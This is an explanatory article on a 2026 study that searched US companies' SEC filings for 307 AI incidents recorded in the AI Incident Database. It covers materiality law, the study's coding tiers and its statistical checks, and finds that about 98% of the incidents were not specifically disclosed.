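# AI incidents missing from company filings: the October 2026 study of 307 cases

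## What US companies must tell investors, and where AI incidents are recorded

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) examined 307 publicly recorded AI incidents (events in which an AI system reportedly caused or contributed to harm) at 21 US-listed companies. They searched for each incident in the reports the company filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, over the next twelve months. They found seven of the incidents. Four were described as events, and three appeared only through a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit. For the other 300, the researchers found at most general language about the risk.

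The study compares company filings with the AI Incident Database (AIID). Companies write their filings for investors, and securities law largely determines what goes into them. The AIID's editors work mainly from news reports and include an incident if an AI system reportedly harmed someone. Some gap between the two is unsurprising, and Chincholikar and Chawla draw no conclusion about whether any company should have reported more.

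### The three forms

A company whose securities trade publicly and which files reports with the SEC is called an issuer. US exchanges list about 4,700 companies, by a figure that the law firm A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) takes from the SEC's chair. Anyone can read their filings free of charge on EDGAR, the SEC's website for them. Three forms matter for AI incidents, and edgar.tools' *SEC form types, explained*, a guide from a filing-data service, gives their deadlines:

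| Form | What it is | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| 10-K | Annual report, with audited accounts | 60 to 90 days after the financial year ends, depending on the company's size |
| 10-Q | Shorter, unaudited report for each of the first three quarters | 40 to 45 days after the quarter ends, depending on size |
| 8-K | Report of a particular event | Four business days after the event, in most cases |

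A 10-K can run to hundreds of pages, and an AI incident could appear in several parts of it. Any mention of AI going wrong is most likely to be in the section called "Risk Factors". Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the parts of a filing outside the accounts, requires companies to describe there the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. The SEC adopted this wording in 2020 in *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105*, which revised requirements that had been largely unchanged for over 30 years. According to the National Law Review, the SEC expected the change to produce risk factors more tailored to each company and fewer generic ones. A 10-Q also has a risk section, but it only has to cover material changes since the last annual report.

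"Legal Proceedings" is a separate section under Item 103 of the same regulation. It covers material lawsuits and government proceedings but not routine business litigation. An AI incident appears there only through such a case, so readers see a case name, a claim and perhaps a regulator. Whether they can identify the incident behind the case depends on how much the company explains.

Companies also report contingent losses in the notes to their accounts, under a heading such as "Commitments and Contingencies". These are costs that depend on something not yet settled, like a verdict. US accounting rules require a company to book such a loss once it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. If the loss is only reasonably possible, the company describes it in a note instead. The 2020 amendments let companies refer readers of Legal Proceedings to these notes instead of repeating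 them, so a search of the legal section alone can miss disclosures.

The 8-K works differently, because a specific event triggers it. *How to Read an 8-K*, from the SEC's Office of Investor Education and Advocacy, explains the main triggers, a few of which could cover the aftermath of an AI failure. Item 2.02 covers announcements of quarterly or annual results. Item 2.05 covers a restructuring that will bring material charges, such as the closure of a business, and Item 2.06 covers a material write-down, meaning a large cut in an asset's recorded value. A company can use Item 7.01 to give important information to the whole market at once instead of to a select few. It can use Item 8.01, "Other Events", to report anything it thinks important that no other item requires.

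None of these triggers is an AI failure as such, and no general US rule required companies to report one in the years that Chincholikar and Chawla studied. A company does not have to file an 8-K just because its chatbot gives dangerous advice, but if it then shuts the chatbot down and takes a large charge, the charge may require a filing.

Some events can also be reported on more than one form. A company that discovers a write-down while preparing its regular accounts may report it in the 10-K or 10-Q instead of an 8-K. Staff guidance from the SEC (2017) allows the same for an event in the four business days before a periodic report. Anyone looking for an incident therefore has to read all three forms.

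Companies may have to disclose less in future. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting them file one semiannual report instead of three 10-Qs, and A&O Shearman describe a line-by-line review of Regulation S-K that aims to remove requirements the SEC considers immaterial. The semiannual option was still a proposal on 24 November 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticised it for overstating the benefits and understating the harms.

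### What "material" means

Nearly every rule described so far uses the word "material." The term comes from two Supreme Court cases unrelated to technology.

The first is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and wanted the rest. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. Northway, a shareholder, sued because the statement left out facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board. An appeals court ruled for Northway, reasoning that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court found this test too loose and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. In other words, a reasonable investor must be likely to have seen the fact as significantly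 altering the "total mix" of information available.

The Court reasoned that if the bar is too low, managers who fear lawsuits will bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information" that doesn't help them make decisions. The case also shows that a fact's importance depends partly on the total mix of information available to investors. The statement had already prominently disclosed the 34% stake and the five National nominees among TSC's ten directors, so the Court would not treat the chairmanship as so obviously important that Northway could win without a trial.

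Twelve years later, in *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al.* (1988), the Court extended this test from shareholder votes to the buying and selling of shares under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against securities fraud. Basic, a supplier to the steel industry, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks. It then agreed to merge with Combustion Engineering, after two years of talks between them. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. Basic argued that merger talks should be immaterial until the two sides had agreed on price and structure. The Court rejected that rule because, although managers could follow it easily, it had no connection to what investors would care about.

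For an event that may or may not happen, the Court replaced a fixed cutoff with a balancing test that weighs the event's "indicated probability" against its "anticipated magnitude" for the company. The law textbook chapter *Duty to Disclose Material Information* (2016) reprints the passage.

The balance can move. Suppose a lender that earns $200 million a year uses an AI tool to score loan applications, and the tool has wrongly rejected several thousand applicants.

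- In January the lender's lawyers see a 5% chance of losing a lawsuit that would cost $300 million. Multiplying the two gives $15 million, or 7.5% of a year's profit.
- The lender will also, with 90% likelihood, have to refund some application fees, at a cost of $200,000. That comes to $180,000, less than a tenth of one percent of profit.
- In June a court lets the lawsuit go forward, and the lawyers now put the chance of losing at 40%. The same multiplication gives $120 million, or 60% of a year's profit.

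The refunds are almost certain, but they are almost certainly too small to matter. The lawsuit's importance was arguable in January and is very hard to deny in June, although nothing about the rejected applicants has changed. Multiplying probability by cost is a simplification, since the Court gave no formula or threshold and insisted that materiality depends on the facts of each case. A small chance of ruin could matter more to investors than its expected cost suggests.

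Materiality measures an AI incident's importance to investors in a particular company, which can differ greatly from the seriousness of the harm to the person who suffered it. A loss that would bankrupt a small firm can be too small to matter to investors in a very large one. Materiality is also separate from the duty to disclose, so a fact can matter to investors when no rule yet requires the company to publish it. In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated arguments about premature disclosure as concerning a company's duty to disclose, not the definition of materiality.

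### A warning and a report of an event

The same invented lender could write two quite different sentences in its 10-K. The first is a warning:

> Our automated lending tools could produce inaccurate or biased decisions, which could expose us to lawsuits and damage our reputation.

The second reports an event:

> In March our automated lending tool wrongly rejected about 4,000 applications, and a lawsuit on behalf of those applicants is pending.

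Both sentences are about the same technology and the same kind of harm, and a keyword search for "automated lending" would return both. But only the second tells an investor that something went wrong. The lender could print the first one, word for word, in the year before the failure, in the year of the failure and in the year after, and a reader who compared the three reports would learn nothing about when the tool failed, or whether it ever did. (A warning phrased as a mere possibility can also bring legal trouble of its own if the thing has already happened.)

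Real filings can also fall in between. A company may write that it has "in the past experienced" errors in its automated systems and may experience more. This statement admits past errors but is too vague to match to a particular event.

Chincholikar and Chawla base their method on the difference between risk factors, which mostly describe kinds of events that could happen, and incident disclosures, which describe one event that has already happened. Research that counts how many companies mention AI risk measures risk factors, and they think it may substantially overstate how well investors can detect actual failures.

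### The AI Incident Database

Identifying events missing from company filings requires a list of events from another source. Chincholikar and Chawla used the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative.

An incident usually starts there as a news story. Members of the public can submit reports, and the people who maintain the database also search for cases. The editors give each event a number and group the reports about it under that number. They also record which organisations reportedly developed the system and which reportedly deployed it (put it to use). Entry titles often include "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly", reflecting the caution of their sources. An entry shows that somebody published an account of harm involving AI, but does not establish that the account is right or that the company named was at fault.

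The archived copy that Chincholikar and Chawla downloaded on 27 July 2026 held 1,597 incidents. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, the database's own survey of recent additions, counts 109 new incident numbers, 1362 to 1470, between the start of February and the end of April 2026. Subtracting 1470 from the July total implies at least 127 more in the following three months, so the database was growing by about 40 entries a month, and perhaps speeding up.

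Part of this growth reflects where the editors looked, so it doesn't measure the rate at which AI causes harm. Many of the additions are older events that the editors had missed, including a 2022 sinus operation in which a navigation system allegedly gave faulty guidance, and a series of Bulgarian advertisements from 2024 with faked endorsements of joint-pain products. The Balkan entries are there because Atherton had been searching that region's press and fact-checking services.

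The types of incident in that batch also affect how easily they can be connected to companies. Scams and consumer fraud with faked video or audio made up the largest group, with 22 of the 109 incidents, followed by political misinformation with 16. The wrongdoer in such cases is often an unknown swindler or propagandist, and a listed company is involved only if its tool made the video or its site carried it. Other entries directly involve a large company's own product. Google's coding tool Antigravity reportedly erased a user's entire drive while trying to clear a cache, and footage from Meta's smart glasses reportedly exposed intimate moments to human reviewers in Kenya. Losing the drive must have been miserable for the user, but it probably wouldn't change the total mix of information for an investor in Google's parent company, Alphabet.

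Nobody has a full list of AI incidents, so it is hard to describe what the database leaves out. Atherton calls the work "always a fraction of the unreported (or underreported) reality" and asks for more submissions from outside the English-speaking press. Journalists seldom hear about failures that a company fixes internally, and they miss many that harm people who don't know an AI system was involved. Chincholikar and Chawla cite an example of underreporting in medicine, a 2011 study by Classen and colleagues which found that adverse events in hospitals may be ten times as common as earlier measurements had suggested. The ratio may be different for AI, but the finding is a reason not to treat 1,597 as the total number of incidents.

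It is also unclear whether the incidents missing from the AIID make the study's disclosure rate too high or too low. Failures that companies repaired quietly probably don't appear in filings either, so including them would lower the share of incidents that investors can see below seven in 307. But the AIID would also miss a bank's credit model failure that got no press coverage, even if the bank explained the loss in a note to its accounts, and the study could not have counted that disclosure.

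## How the study traced 307 incidents into company filings

Chincholikar and Chawla stored their July 2026 copy of the AIID with a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if even one character is edited. A fixed copy matters because the live database keeps changing. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, warn that merging two duplicate names can change a company's incident count without any new incident.

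The researchers kept incidents dated 2019 to 2026 and then removed every one they could not tie to a US-listed company that files the SEC's domestic forms:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| (Full copy of the database) | | 1,597 |
| No incident date from 2019 to 2026 | 208 | 1,389 |
| Private company | 243 | 1,146 |
| Organisation not identified with enough confidence | 400 | 746 |
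| Only generic or individual actors named | 398 | 348 |
| Foreign-listed company | 26 | 322 |
| Company since delisted | 15 | 307 |

More than three-quarters of the 1,389 dated incidents drop out this way.

The generic actors appear in records where the editors don't know who was behind an event, so they enter a role such as "scammers" instead of a name. The AI Incident Database's *Malicious actors* page includes the fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon that circulated in May 2023. The hoax reportedly caused a brief dip in the stock market, and the record lists investors among those harmed. But it identifies the system's developers and users only by category, such as "image generation technology developers", so there are no company filings to search. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* lists the developer as unknown in almost half of reported incidents.

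Private companies have no 10-K, which excludes some of the best-known AI companies. For example, several records Atherton lists as added between May and July 2026 allege that people consulted ChatGPT before violent acts, but its developer, OpenAI, had no listed shares.

Some of the 400 unidentified organisations could be listed companies, or subsidiaries of them, under names the researchers couldn't place. Leaving them out was the cautious choice, because a wrong match would mean searching the filings of a company that had no reason to mention the incident. The study would then count a matching error as a missing disclosure.

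### From a name in the database to a listed company

The AIID's editors list parent companies, subsidiaries and products as separate entries. A Waymo robotaxi crash therefore appears under Waymo, while the filings that might mention it are Alphabet's. Chincholikar and Chawla built a lookup table to match names in the database to companies registered with the SEC. They linked 47 of the 307 incidents to a listed parent through a subsidiary, product or platform, most often Waymo (17) or General Motors' Cruise (12).

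Ownership changes over time, so the researchers checked each of these links against dated records. Forty-four links held, and two involved products developed in-house, so there was no purchase date to check. The one that failed was for incident 501, in which an insurer stopped paying for an elderly Wisconsin woman's care after an algorithm had predicted a rapid recovery. The AI Incident Database's *NaviHealth* page lists naviHealth as the developer and dates the event to June 2019. UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth only in 2020, according to a news report in the database, so in 2019 it had no reason to tell its shareholders about the case. The researchers kept the incident in the main sample but reran their analysis on a corrected sample of 303, which excluded this case and three others that failed their review.

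The study also excluded every company that has since left the stock exchange, which ruled out at least one usable case. According to *Incident 103* in the AI Incident Database, researchers found that Twitter's photo-cropping tool favoured white people's and women's faces. The database dates this to September 2020, when Twitter was still listed and filing reports.

Some records name several companies. The study assigns each incident to exactly one, in this order of preference:

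1. a US company that files in its own name
2. the US parent of a named subsidiary
3. a delisted company
4. a foreign company

If a tie remained, the study ranked the organisation that used the system ahead of the one that built it. Twenty-seven of the 307 incidents had at least two listed candidates, and one had five. In 22 of the 27, at least two candidates were US filers, but the researchers searched the filings of only one. If another candidate described the incident to its investors, the study would have missed it.

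The study relies on the AIID for who was involved in each incident. Chincholikar and Chawla then sorted the incidents again by how directly the company was involved. The company had both built and used the system in 222 incidents, only built it in 49, and only used it in 14. In another 14, it hosted what somebody else did, as a social network does when a user posts a faked video. The last 8 mention the company without any evident role, and in some of these the company was itself harmed. Companies could hardly be expected to say much in a 10-K about the 22 incidents in these last two groups.

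The 307 incidents belong to just 21 companies. Alphabet has 86, Meta 81, Tesla 36 and Microsoft 35, together 78% of the sample. The researchers measure this concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of each company's squared share, and get 0.18, about what five or six companies with equal numbers of incidents would produce. The headline percentage therefore mostly describes how a few very large technology companies write their filings. An incident is also least likely to be material at these companies because of their size.

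The counts are no ranking of safety, either, since Alphabet and Meta have many products and a great deal of press coverage.

### Searching a year of filings

For each incident, the researchers collected every 8-K, 10-Q and 10-K that the matched company filed in the twelve months from the incident date. Suppose that on 14 May 2024 a face-recognition camera in the Dayton store of a listed supermarket chain misidentifies a shopper as a known shoplifter, and guards hold her for an hour. A local newspaper reports it, and the AIID's editors create a record. The search would cover the three quarterly reports, one annual report and any 8-Ks that the chain filed up to 14 May 2025.

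The search terms came in three families:

- **The event:** the system, product, organisation or incident in the AIID record, here "Dayton" or the name of the camera system.
- **The technology:** "facial recognition" or "biometric".
- **The harm:** "misidentified", "wrongful detention" and the like.

Chincholikar and Chawla read the passages their search found, along with the surrounding text, instead of counting keywords. They also read the Risk Factors and Legal Proceedings sections of the first annual report after each incident, whether or not the search had found anything there. The search could have missed a disclosure because a company's lawyers may describe an event in words that journalists would not use.

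A year is long enough to include a full round of regular reports, but not always the annual report covering the year of the incident. If the shopper had been detained on 20 January 2024, and the chain publishes its annual report each February, the only 10-K in the window would be the one about 2023, and the one about 2024 would come out a few weeks too late. The researchers therefore recalculated their results with windows of 18 and 24 months, and also with one of six. For 55 of the 307 incidents, the full twelve months had not yet passed when the study was done.

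The start date can be a problem too. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, editors use the date of the event or first harm if they can establish it, and otherwise the date of a lawsuit or news report. Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people in Turkey in February 2023, and the record of this incident was added between May and July 2026. A twelve-month window starting on the incident date ends in February 2024. When harm comes to light slowly, most or all of the window may pass before the public, or even the company, knows that anything went wrong.

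The study measures whether an incident is visible in three SEC forms, though investors have many other ways to learn of one. The researchers did not search earnings calls, investor presentations, company websites and blogs, court records, regulators' announcements, or press releases that the company had not filed with the SEC. If the supermarket's chief executive had discussed the Dayton camera at length on an earnings call, the researchers would still have counted the incident as not identifiable.

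### The four tiers

Each incident received one of four codes, according to the strongest disclosure found anywhere in the window. Here is how passages in the supermarket's filings would be coded, all of them as invented as the incident:

| Code | What the filing must contain | Invented passage |
|---|---|---|
| T1, incident-specific disclosure | Enough facts to identify the event | "In May 2024 a security system in our Dayton store wrongly matched a customer to a list of suspected shoplifters, and staff detained her." |
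| T2, legal-consequence disclosure | A lawsuit, investigation, settlement or similar result of the incident, without the detail T1 requires | "We are defending a lawsuit in Ohio that alleges false imprisonment." |
| T3, generic risk language | The same class of technology or the same class of harm, but not the event | "Our use of facial recognition could lead to the wrongful detention of customers." |
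| T4, no related disclosure | None of the above | "Failures of our information technology could disrupt our stores and expose us to litigation." |

The T1 passage never mentions AI, and it doesn't have to as long as the facts make clear which event it is about. T1 and T2 are therefore close. If the chain added "in our Dayton store in May 2024" to the sentence about the lawsuit, a coder could reasonably move that sentence up to T1.

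The study groups T1 and T2 as substantive disclosure and T3 and T4 as the disclosure shadow. "Disclosure shadow" describes what the search found and does not imply a breach of duty.

T3 needs the most exact definition, because the great majority of incidents ended up there. A passage qualifies if it names at least one class that fits the incident, from either of two lists of nine:

- **Technology:** self-driving and driver assistance; robots and other physical automation; generative models and chatbots; recommendation and ranking; content moderation; ad targeting and delivery; computer vision and biometrics; speech and language processing; and scoring that sets prices or decides who is eligible for something.
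- **Harm:** physical safety; discrimination and bias; privacy and surveillance; harm to minors and self-harm; misinformation and harmful content; economic and financial harm; intellectual property and training data; poor service and errors; and legal rights and due process.

General references to "technology risks" or "litigation risks" fail the test, which is why the last passage in the table is T4. Mentions of AI with no link to the technology or harm in question also fail. The researchers also ignored lists of subsidiaries, routine mentions of product names, and earnings releases that promote AI as an opportunity.

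This test is still easy to meet. A large internet company discusses privacy in nearly every annual report, and under the study's wording such a passage is enough for an incident that harmed someone's privacy, whatever the technology. Chincholikar and Chawla later split the tier in two to separate close matches from loose ones. T3a passages, like the one in the table, match the incident on both lists, while T3b passages match on only one, for example "Laws on facial recognition are changing, which may raise our costs." They put unclear cases in T3b.

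The researchers did not check whether the generic language was already in the company's filings before the incident. A T3 code therefore can't show that the company added a warning in response to the incident, or that it used a vague warning in place of a report.

The line between T3 and T4 is not always obvious either. In Incident 350 of the AI Incident Database, a delivery robot made by Serve Robotics rolled through a crime scene that police had taped off. The study's dataset codes the incident as T4, but the coding log records it as T3, with a written reason. The headline figure is the same either way, since both codes belong to the shadow.

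### What the analysis plan guards against

Chincholikar and Chawla wrote down their main choices in an analysis plan and hashed it, as they had done with the database file. The plan covers how to build the sample, the four tiers, the percentages to report, and the checks on reliability and robustness. Such a plan makes it harder for researchers to try several versions of an analysis and present the most striking one as the one they had planned. Readers can compare the article with the plan, which is in the published replication files, and could see if, for example, the researchers had planned on a twelve-month window but switched to six months for a more dramatic result.

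The main limit of this protection is timing. The authors fixed the plan "prior to final estimation", meaning before they calculated the final results, which could be well after they had matched companies and read filings. The article gives no date for the plan and names no outside registry that received it. A hash can show that a document hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not when that was. So the authors could already have had a good idea of what the filings contained when they settled the definitions.

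This probably matters less for the headline result than it would in most studies. Only seven of the 307 incidents reached T1 or T2. Another 24 would have to move up from T3 or T4 for the shadow to fall to 90%, and a small change to the definitions seems unlikely to move that many. The plan matters more for the finer comparisons, several of which it did not include. The authors say they had not planned the split of T3 into T3a and T3b, the sorting by type of involvement, the checks on ownership dates or the alternative ways of choosing among several companies.

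A plan also doesn't prevent or correct mistakes in the underlying work. If a coder overlooks a paragraph, the planned calculation will include the error.

### The quantity the study estimates

The study's percentages are conditional probabilities. Written out, the main one is:

> Pr( T1 or T2 in a Form 8-K, 10-K or 10-Q within 12 months | the incident is in the AIID, its record names an identifiable organisation, and that organisation can be matched to a US-listed domestic filer )

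The bar means "given that", and each of the three conditions after it is a step at which incidents drop out.

**Publicity.** The incident has to have drawn enough coverage for the AIID's editors to record it. An unknown number fail here.

**Identifiability.** The record has to name an organisation as developer or deployer. The 398 incidents with only generic or individual actors fail here.

The researchers kept an incident only if they could match the organisation to a US-listed company that files the domestic forms. This step removed 684 incidents because the organisation was private, unidentified, foreign or delisted.

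Many of these losses do not affect the estimate, because private companies file no 10-Ks and their incidents fall outside the question. But any listed companies among the 400 unidentified organisations belong in the calculation. They may well be smaller and more obscure than Alphabet or Meta, so an incident would more often be material to them. In that case, the true disclosure rate for listed companies with incidents in the AIID would be somewhat higher than the study's figure. This is a guess, and Chincholikar and Chawla make no claim about which way the selection biases their result.

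## What the study found, and how firm the numbers are

Chincholikar and Chawla sorted the 307 incidents as follows:

| Code | Incidents | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, incident-specific disclosure | 4 | 1.3% | 0.4–3.3% |
| T2, legal-consequence disclosure | 3 | 1.0% | 0.2–2.8% |
| T3, generic risk language | 278 | 90.6% | 86.7–93.6% |
| T4, no related disclosure | 22 | 7.2% | 4.5–10.6% |
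| Substantive disclosure (T1 and T2) | 7 | 2.3% | 0.9–4.6% |
| Disclosure shadow (T3 and T4) | 300 | 97.7% | 95.4–99.1% |

For about nine in ten incidents, the company's filings over the next year discussed the same class of technology or harm without identifying the event.

The intervals show how much chance alone could have moved each share. If every incident had the same probability of a T1 disclosure, and disclosures were independent of each other, 4 in 307 would be an unsurprising result for any probability between 0.4% and 3.3%. The researchers used the Clopper–Pearson method, which suits very small counts because it uses exact binomial probabilities.

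The assumption that incidents are independent is doubtful, though. Two of the four T1 incidents involve Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In the AI Incident Database, incident 596 concerns a federal investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians, and incident 726 concerns a Cruise car that reportedly struck a pedestrian and dragged the person 20 feet. The record of the investigation mentions one severe injury, so the two incidents may overlap. A company that writes about one in its annual report will probably write about the other.

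To allow for this, the researchers ran a bootstrap clustered by company. They built 10,000 artificial samples by drawing whole companies at random from the 21, each with all its incidents, and recalculated the shadow for each sample. The result was 97.5%, with a wider interval of 93.9% to 99.6%. This interval is rough too, because there were only 21 companies to draw from.

Neither method allows for mistakes in matching, searching or coding.

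### How closely the warnings fit

Of the 278 T3 incidents, 84 have a passage that matches both the technology and the harm (T3a). The other 194 have one that matches only the technology or only the harm (T3b). For those 194 and the 22 incidents in T4, the filings contained at most weakly related language. Together, these 216 incidents make up 70.4% of the sample (interval 64.9–75.4%).

The 70.4% is less firm than the 97.7%, because it depends on how the researchers defined their nine families of technology and nine of harm. Their rule of putting unclear cases in T3b also raises the 70.4%. When they repeated the split with a narrower list of words, they got 80 close matches instead of 84, which would make the figure 71.7%. The choice between those two lists therefore matters little.

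### Severity, role, type and year

One might expect companies to report their worst incidents. The researchers graded each incident by the harm it reportedly caused:

| Severity | Incidents | T1 or T2 | Share (95% interval) | Close match only (T3a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 42 | 2 | 4.8% (0.6–16.2%) | 19 (45%) |
| Moderate | 50 | 1 | 2.0% (0.1–10.6%) | 20 (40%) |
| Limited | 215 | 4 | 1.9% (0.5–4.7%) | 45 (21%) |

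The researchers then ran a permutation test, which shuffles the severity labels among the incidents thousands of times and counts how often chance produces differences at least as large as the real ones. Shuffling produced differences that large 61% of the time (p = 0.61), so the test gives no evidence that severity matters.

The study also gives hardly any evidence that severity doesn't affect disclosure. Chincholikar and Chawla calculated the test's power, which is how often it would detect a real difference of a given size. With this few disclosures, if companies disclosed severe incidents three times as often as limited ones, the test would detect the difference only 23.3% of the time. It would detect a fivefold difference 56.1% of the time. To reach the customary 80%, the rate for severe incidents would have to be about 13%, roughly seven times the rate for limited ones. The observed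 rate for severe incidents is about two and a half times the rate for limited ones, and the test would usually miss a real difference of that size.

The grades are also uncertain. Only 40 of the 307 incidents had a grade from an outside source, the CSET AI Harm taxonomy, and just one of those reached T1 or T2. The researchers graded the other 267 with their own rubric, and no second coder fully checked those grades.

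The last column of the table has a clearer pattern, which the researchers don't test. Close-matching warnings accompany 42% of severe and moderate incidents but only 21% of limited ones. Cars are a likely reason. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents to company filings by type of risk and found that warnings specific to the system involved were concentrated at Tesla, whose risk factors describe crashes with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. An injury in a Tesla would therefore tend to be both serious and closely matched by a warning. If so, the pattern has more to do with what carmakers put in their filings than with severity.

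The comparison by company role uses the AIID's own developer and deployer labels, even for the 22 incidents in which the company was only a host or only mentioned. By those labels, companies made no T1 or T2 disclosure for the 58 incidents in which they had only built the system. They disclosed 2 of the 14 incidents in which they had only used it, and 5 of the 235 in which they had done both.

The statistical significance of this difference depends on how the incidents are grouped. With three groups, the test gives p = 0.024, below the usual threshold of 0.05. When the researchers merged the two groups of deployers and compared them with pure developers, they got p = 0.355. The three-group result depends on the two disclosures among the 14, and dropping either one raises its p-value to about 0.22. The zero among developers is weak evidence of a difference, since seven disclosures scattered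 at random over 307 incidents would miss all 58 developer incidents about 23% of the time. Chincholikar and Chawla treat the pattern as a hypothesis for later work, which seems right.

The same caution applies to types of incident. None of the 70 incidents of misinformation or harmful content led to a T1 or T2 disclosure, and neither did any of the 57 errors by generative AI. By chance alone, a group of 70 incidents would have no such disclosures about 16% of the time, and a group of 57 about 23% of the time.

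The study also found no detectable increase in incident disclosure over the years (z = −0.28, p = 0.78). All seven disclosed incidents date from 2021 or later, but so do 257 of the 307 incidents overall. With only seven disclosures, the trend test is about as weak as the severity test and could have missed a modest rise. Warnings did become more common. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, the share of incidents whose type of risk the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in early 2026.

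### Whether two coders see the same seven

A second coder independently classified 68 of the incidents: all seven in T1 and T2, 40 from T3 and 21 of the 22 in T4. The two coders agreed on 58 of the 68, or 85.3%. Rare and difficult cases make up a much larger share of this sample than of the full set, so the researchers also weighted it to resemble all 307 incidents and estimated agreement at 90.9%.

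Raw agreement can flatter coders when one answer is very common, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

> κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Overall kappa was 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The researchers also calculated kappa for each code against all the others. T4 scored highest, at 0.79, followed by T3 (0.76) and T1 (0.73), while the score for T2 was slightly negative, at −0.023.

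The second coder had rejected all three T2 codes, moving one incident to T1, one to T3 and one to T4. The published kappa fits a second coder who used T2 exactly once, for some other incident. In that case the coders agreed on whether an incident was T2 for 64 of the 68, or 94.12%, almost always because both thought it wasn't. But two coders who each used the code so rarely, and at random, would be expected to agree 94.25% of the time:

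> κ = (0.9412 − 0.9425) / (1 − 0.9425) ≈ −0.023

Kappa can be low or negative for a rare category even when the coders mostly agree. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends looking at each category's kappa for that reason. Chincholikar and Chawla also report an overall score of 0.82 on Gwet's AC1, a measure that is less sensitive to rare categories. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* explains that the two scales are not comparable, so the 0.82 is not a better score than the kappa of 0.73.

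The paradox doesn't explain the poor agreement on T2, though, because the coders didn't agree on even one case. Three cases are too few to prove the category unworkable, but nothing in the study shows that two people can apply it consistently. The researchers accept this and treat T1 as their main measure and the total of seven as an upper limit.

They also reviewed the three disputed incidents against their codebook and moved one, about General Motors' OnStar Smart Driver, up to T1. That made five T1 and two T2 incidents, still seven in total. (The severity and role figures above use these revised codes.) If the remaining two disputed incidents belonged in T3 instead, the total would be five, so the researchers put the number of substantive disclosures between five and seven, or 1.6% to 2.3% of the sample.

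That range covers only the doubt about T2. The coders disagreed on ten incidents, and in four of them one coder saw a substantive disclosure where the other saw none. The T2 incidents are two of these four, and the first coder must have placed the other two in T1, T3 or T4. Chincholikar and Chawla don't identify those two in the article, although their replication files include a log of disagreements. If those two could also go either way, the range would widen to between 3 and 9.

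If there were nine disclosures instead of seven, 97.1% of the incidents would still be missing from company filings. But the second coder saw only 40 of the 278 T3 incidents, so each one that belonged in a higher category would represent about seven in the full sample. The researchers did recheck the filings behind all seven disclosures after the first round of coding, and kept them.

### The biggest companies and the rest

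Only 4 of the 21 companies made any substantive disclosure. Combining the study's tables gives this breakdown:

| Company | Incidents | T1 or T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 86 | 0 |
| Meta | 81 | 2 |
| Tesla | 36 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 35 | 0 |
| Amazon | 16 | 0 |
| **Five companies with most incidents** | **254** | **3 (1.2%)** |
| General Motors | 14 | 3 |
| Fifteen other companies | 39 | 1 |
| **All sixteen others** | **53** | **4 (7.5%)** |

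The sixteen companies with fewer incidents disclosed about six times as large a share of their incidents as the top five did. They did not disclose 49 of their 53 incidents, or 92.5%, which is the lowest undisclosed share in the study.

The numbers are too small to attribute this difference to company size, even though an incident is more likely to be material to a smaller company. The 95% interval for 4 of 53 runs from about 2% to 18%. Three of the four disclosures came from General Motors, a large company, and two of those are the Cruise incidents that may overlap. The fifteen other companies disclosed 1 of 39 incidents, or 2.6%, which is not far from the rate among the top five.

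The headline figure doesn't depend on any one company's habits. When the researchers left out one company at a time, the shadow ranged from 96.8% (without Alphabet) to 98.6% (without General Motors). But the results are weak evidence about a typical listed company, because thousands of companies file with the SEC and only 53 of the study's incidents come from outside the five companies that account for most of them.

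### What the other checks can show

Chincholikar and Chawla recalculated the shadow under many other conditions. The results run from 92.5% to 99.0%:

| Possible objection | Check | Incidents | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year is an arbitrary window | Six months | 307 | 99.0% |
| Companies may need more than a year | 18 or 24 months | 307 | 97.7% |
| Some incidents are too recent | Only those with a full year of filings | 252 | 97.2% |
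| Older incidents may be different | Only 2021 and later | 257 | 97.3% |
| Most incidents are minor | Only severe ones | 42 | 95.2% |
| Two companies dominate | Without Alphabet and Meta | 140 | 96.4% |
| The company was only a host or only mentioned | Without those incidents | 285 | 97.5% |
| Some company matches are wrong | Corrected sample | 303 | 97.7% |
| A second coder chose another company | Without those incidents | 293 | 97.6% |

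The close agreement between these figures is weaker confirmation than it looks, because several of the checks could hardly have come out differently. The last three remove between 4 and 22 incidents, all of them from the shadow. The seven disclosures stay in, and seven out of 285 is nearly the same share as seven out of 307. These checks do show that a few doubtful incidents aren't inflating the shadow, but they can't reveal a disclosure that the researchers overlooked, because they didn't involve searching any new filings.

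The longer windows are more informative because they could have turned up new disclosures. Only three of the seven incidents appeared within six months, and the other four appeared between six months and a year. No more appeared in the second year, even though lawsuits may have progressed and regulators may have finished their investigations by then. The choice of twelve months therefore seems to matter little, though some lawsuits last much longer than two years, and 55 incidents lacked even one full year of filings.

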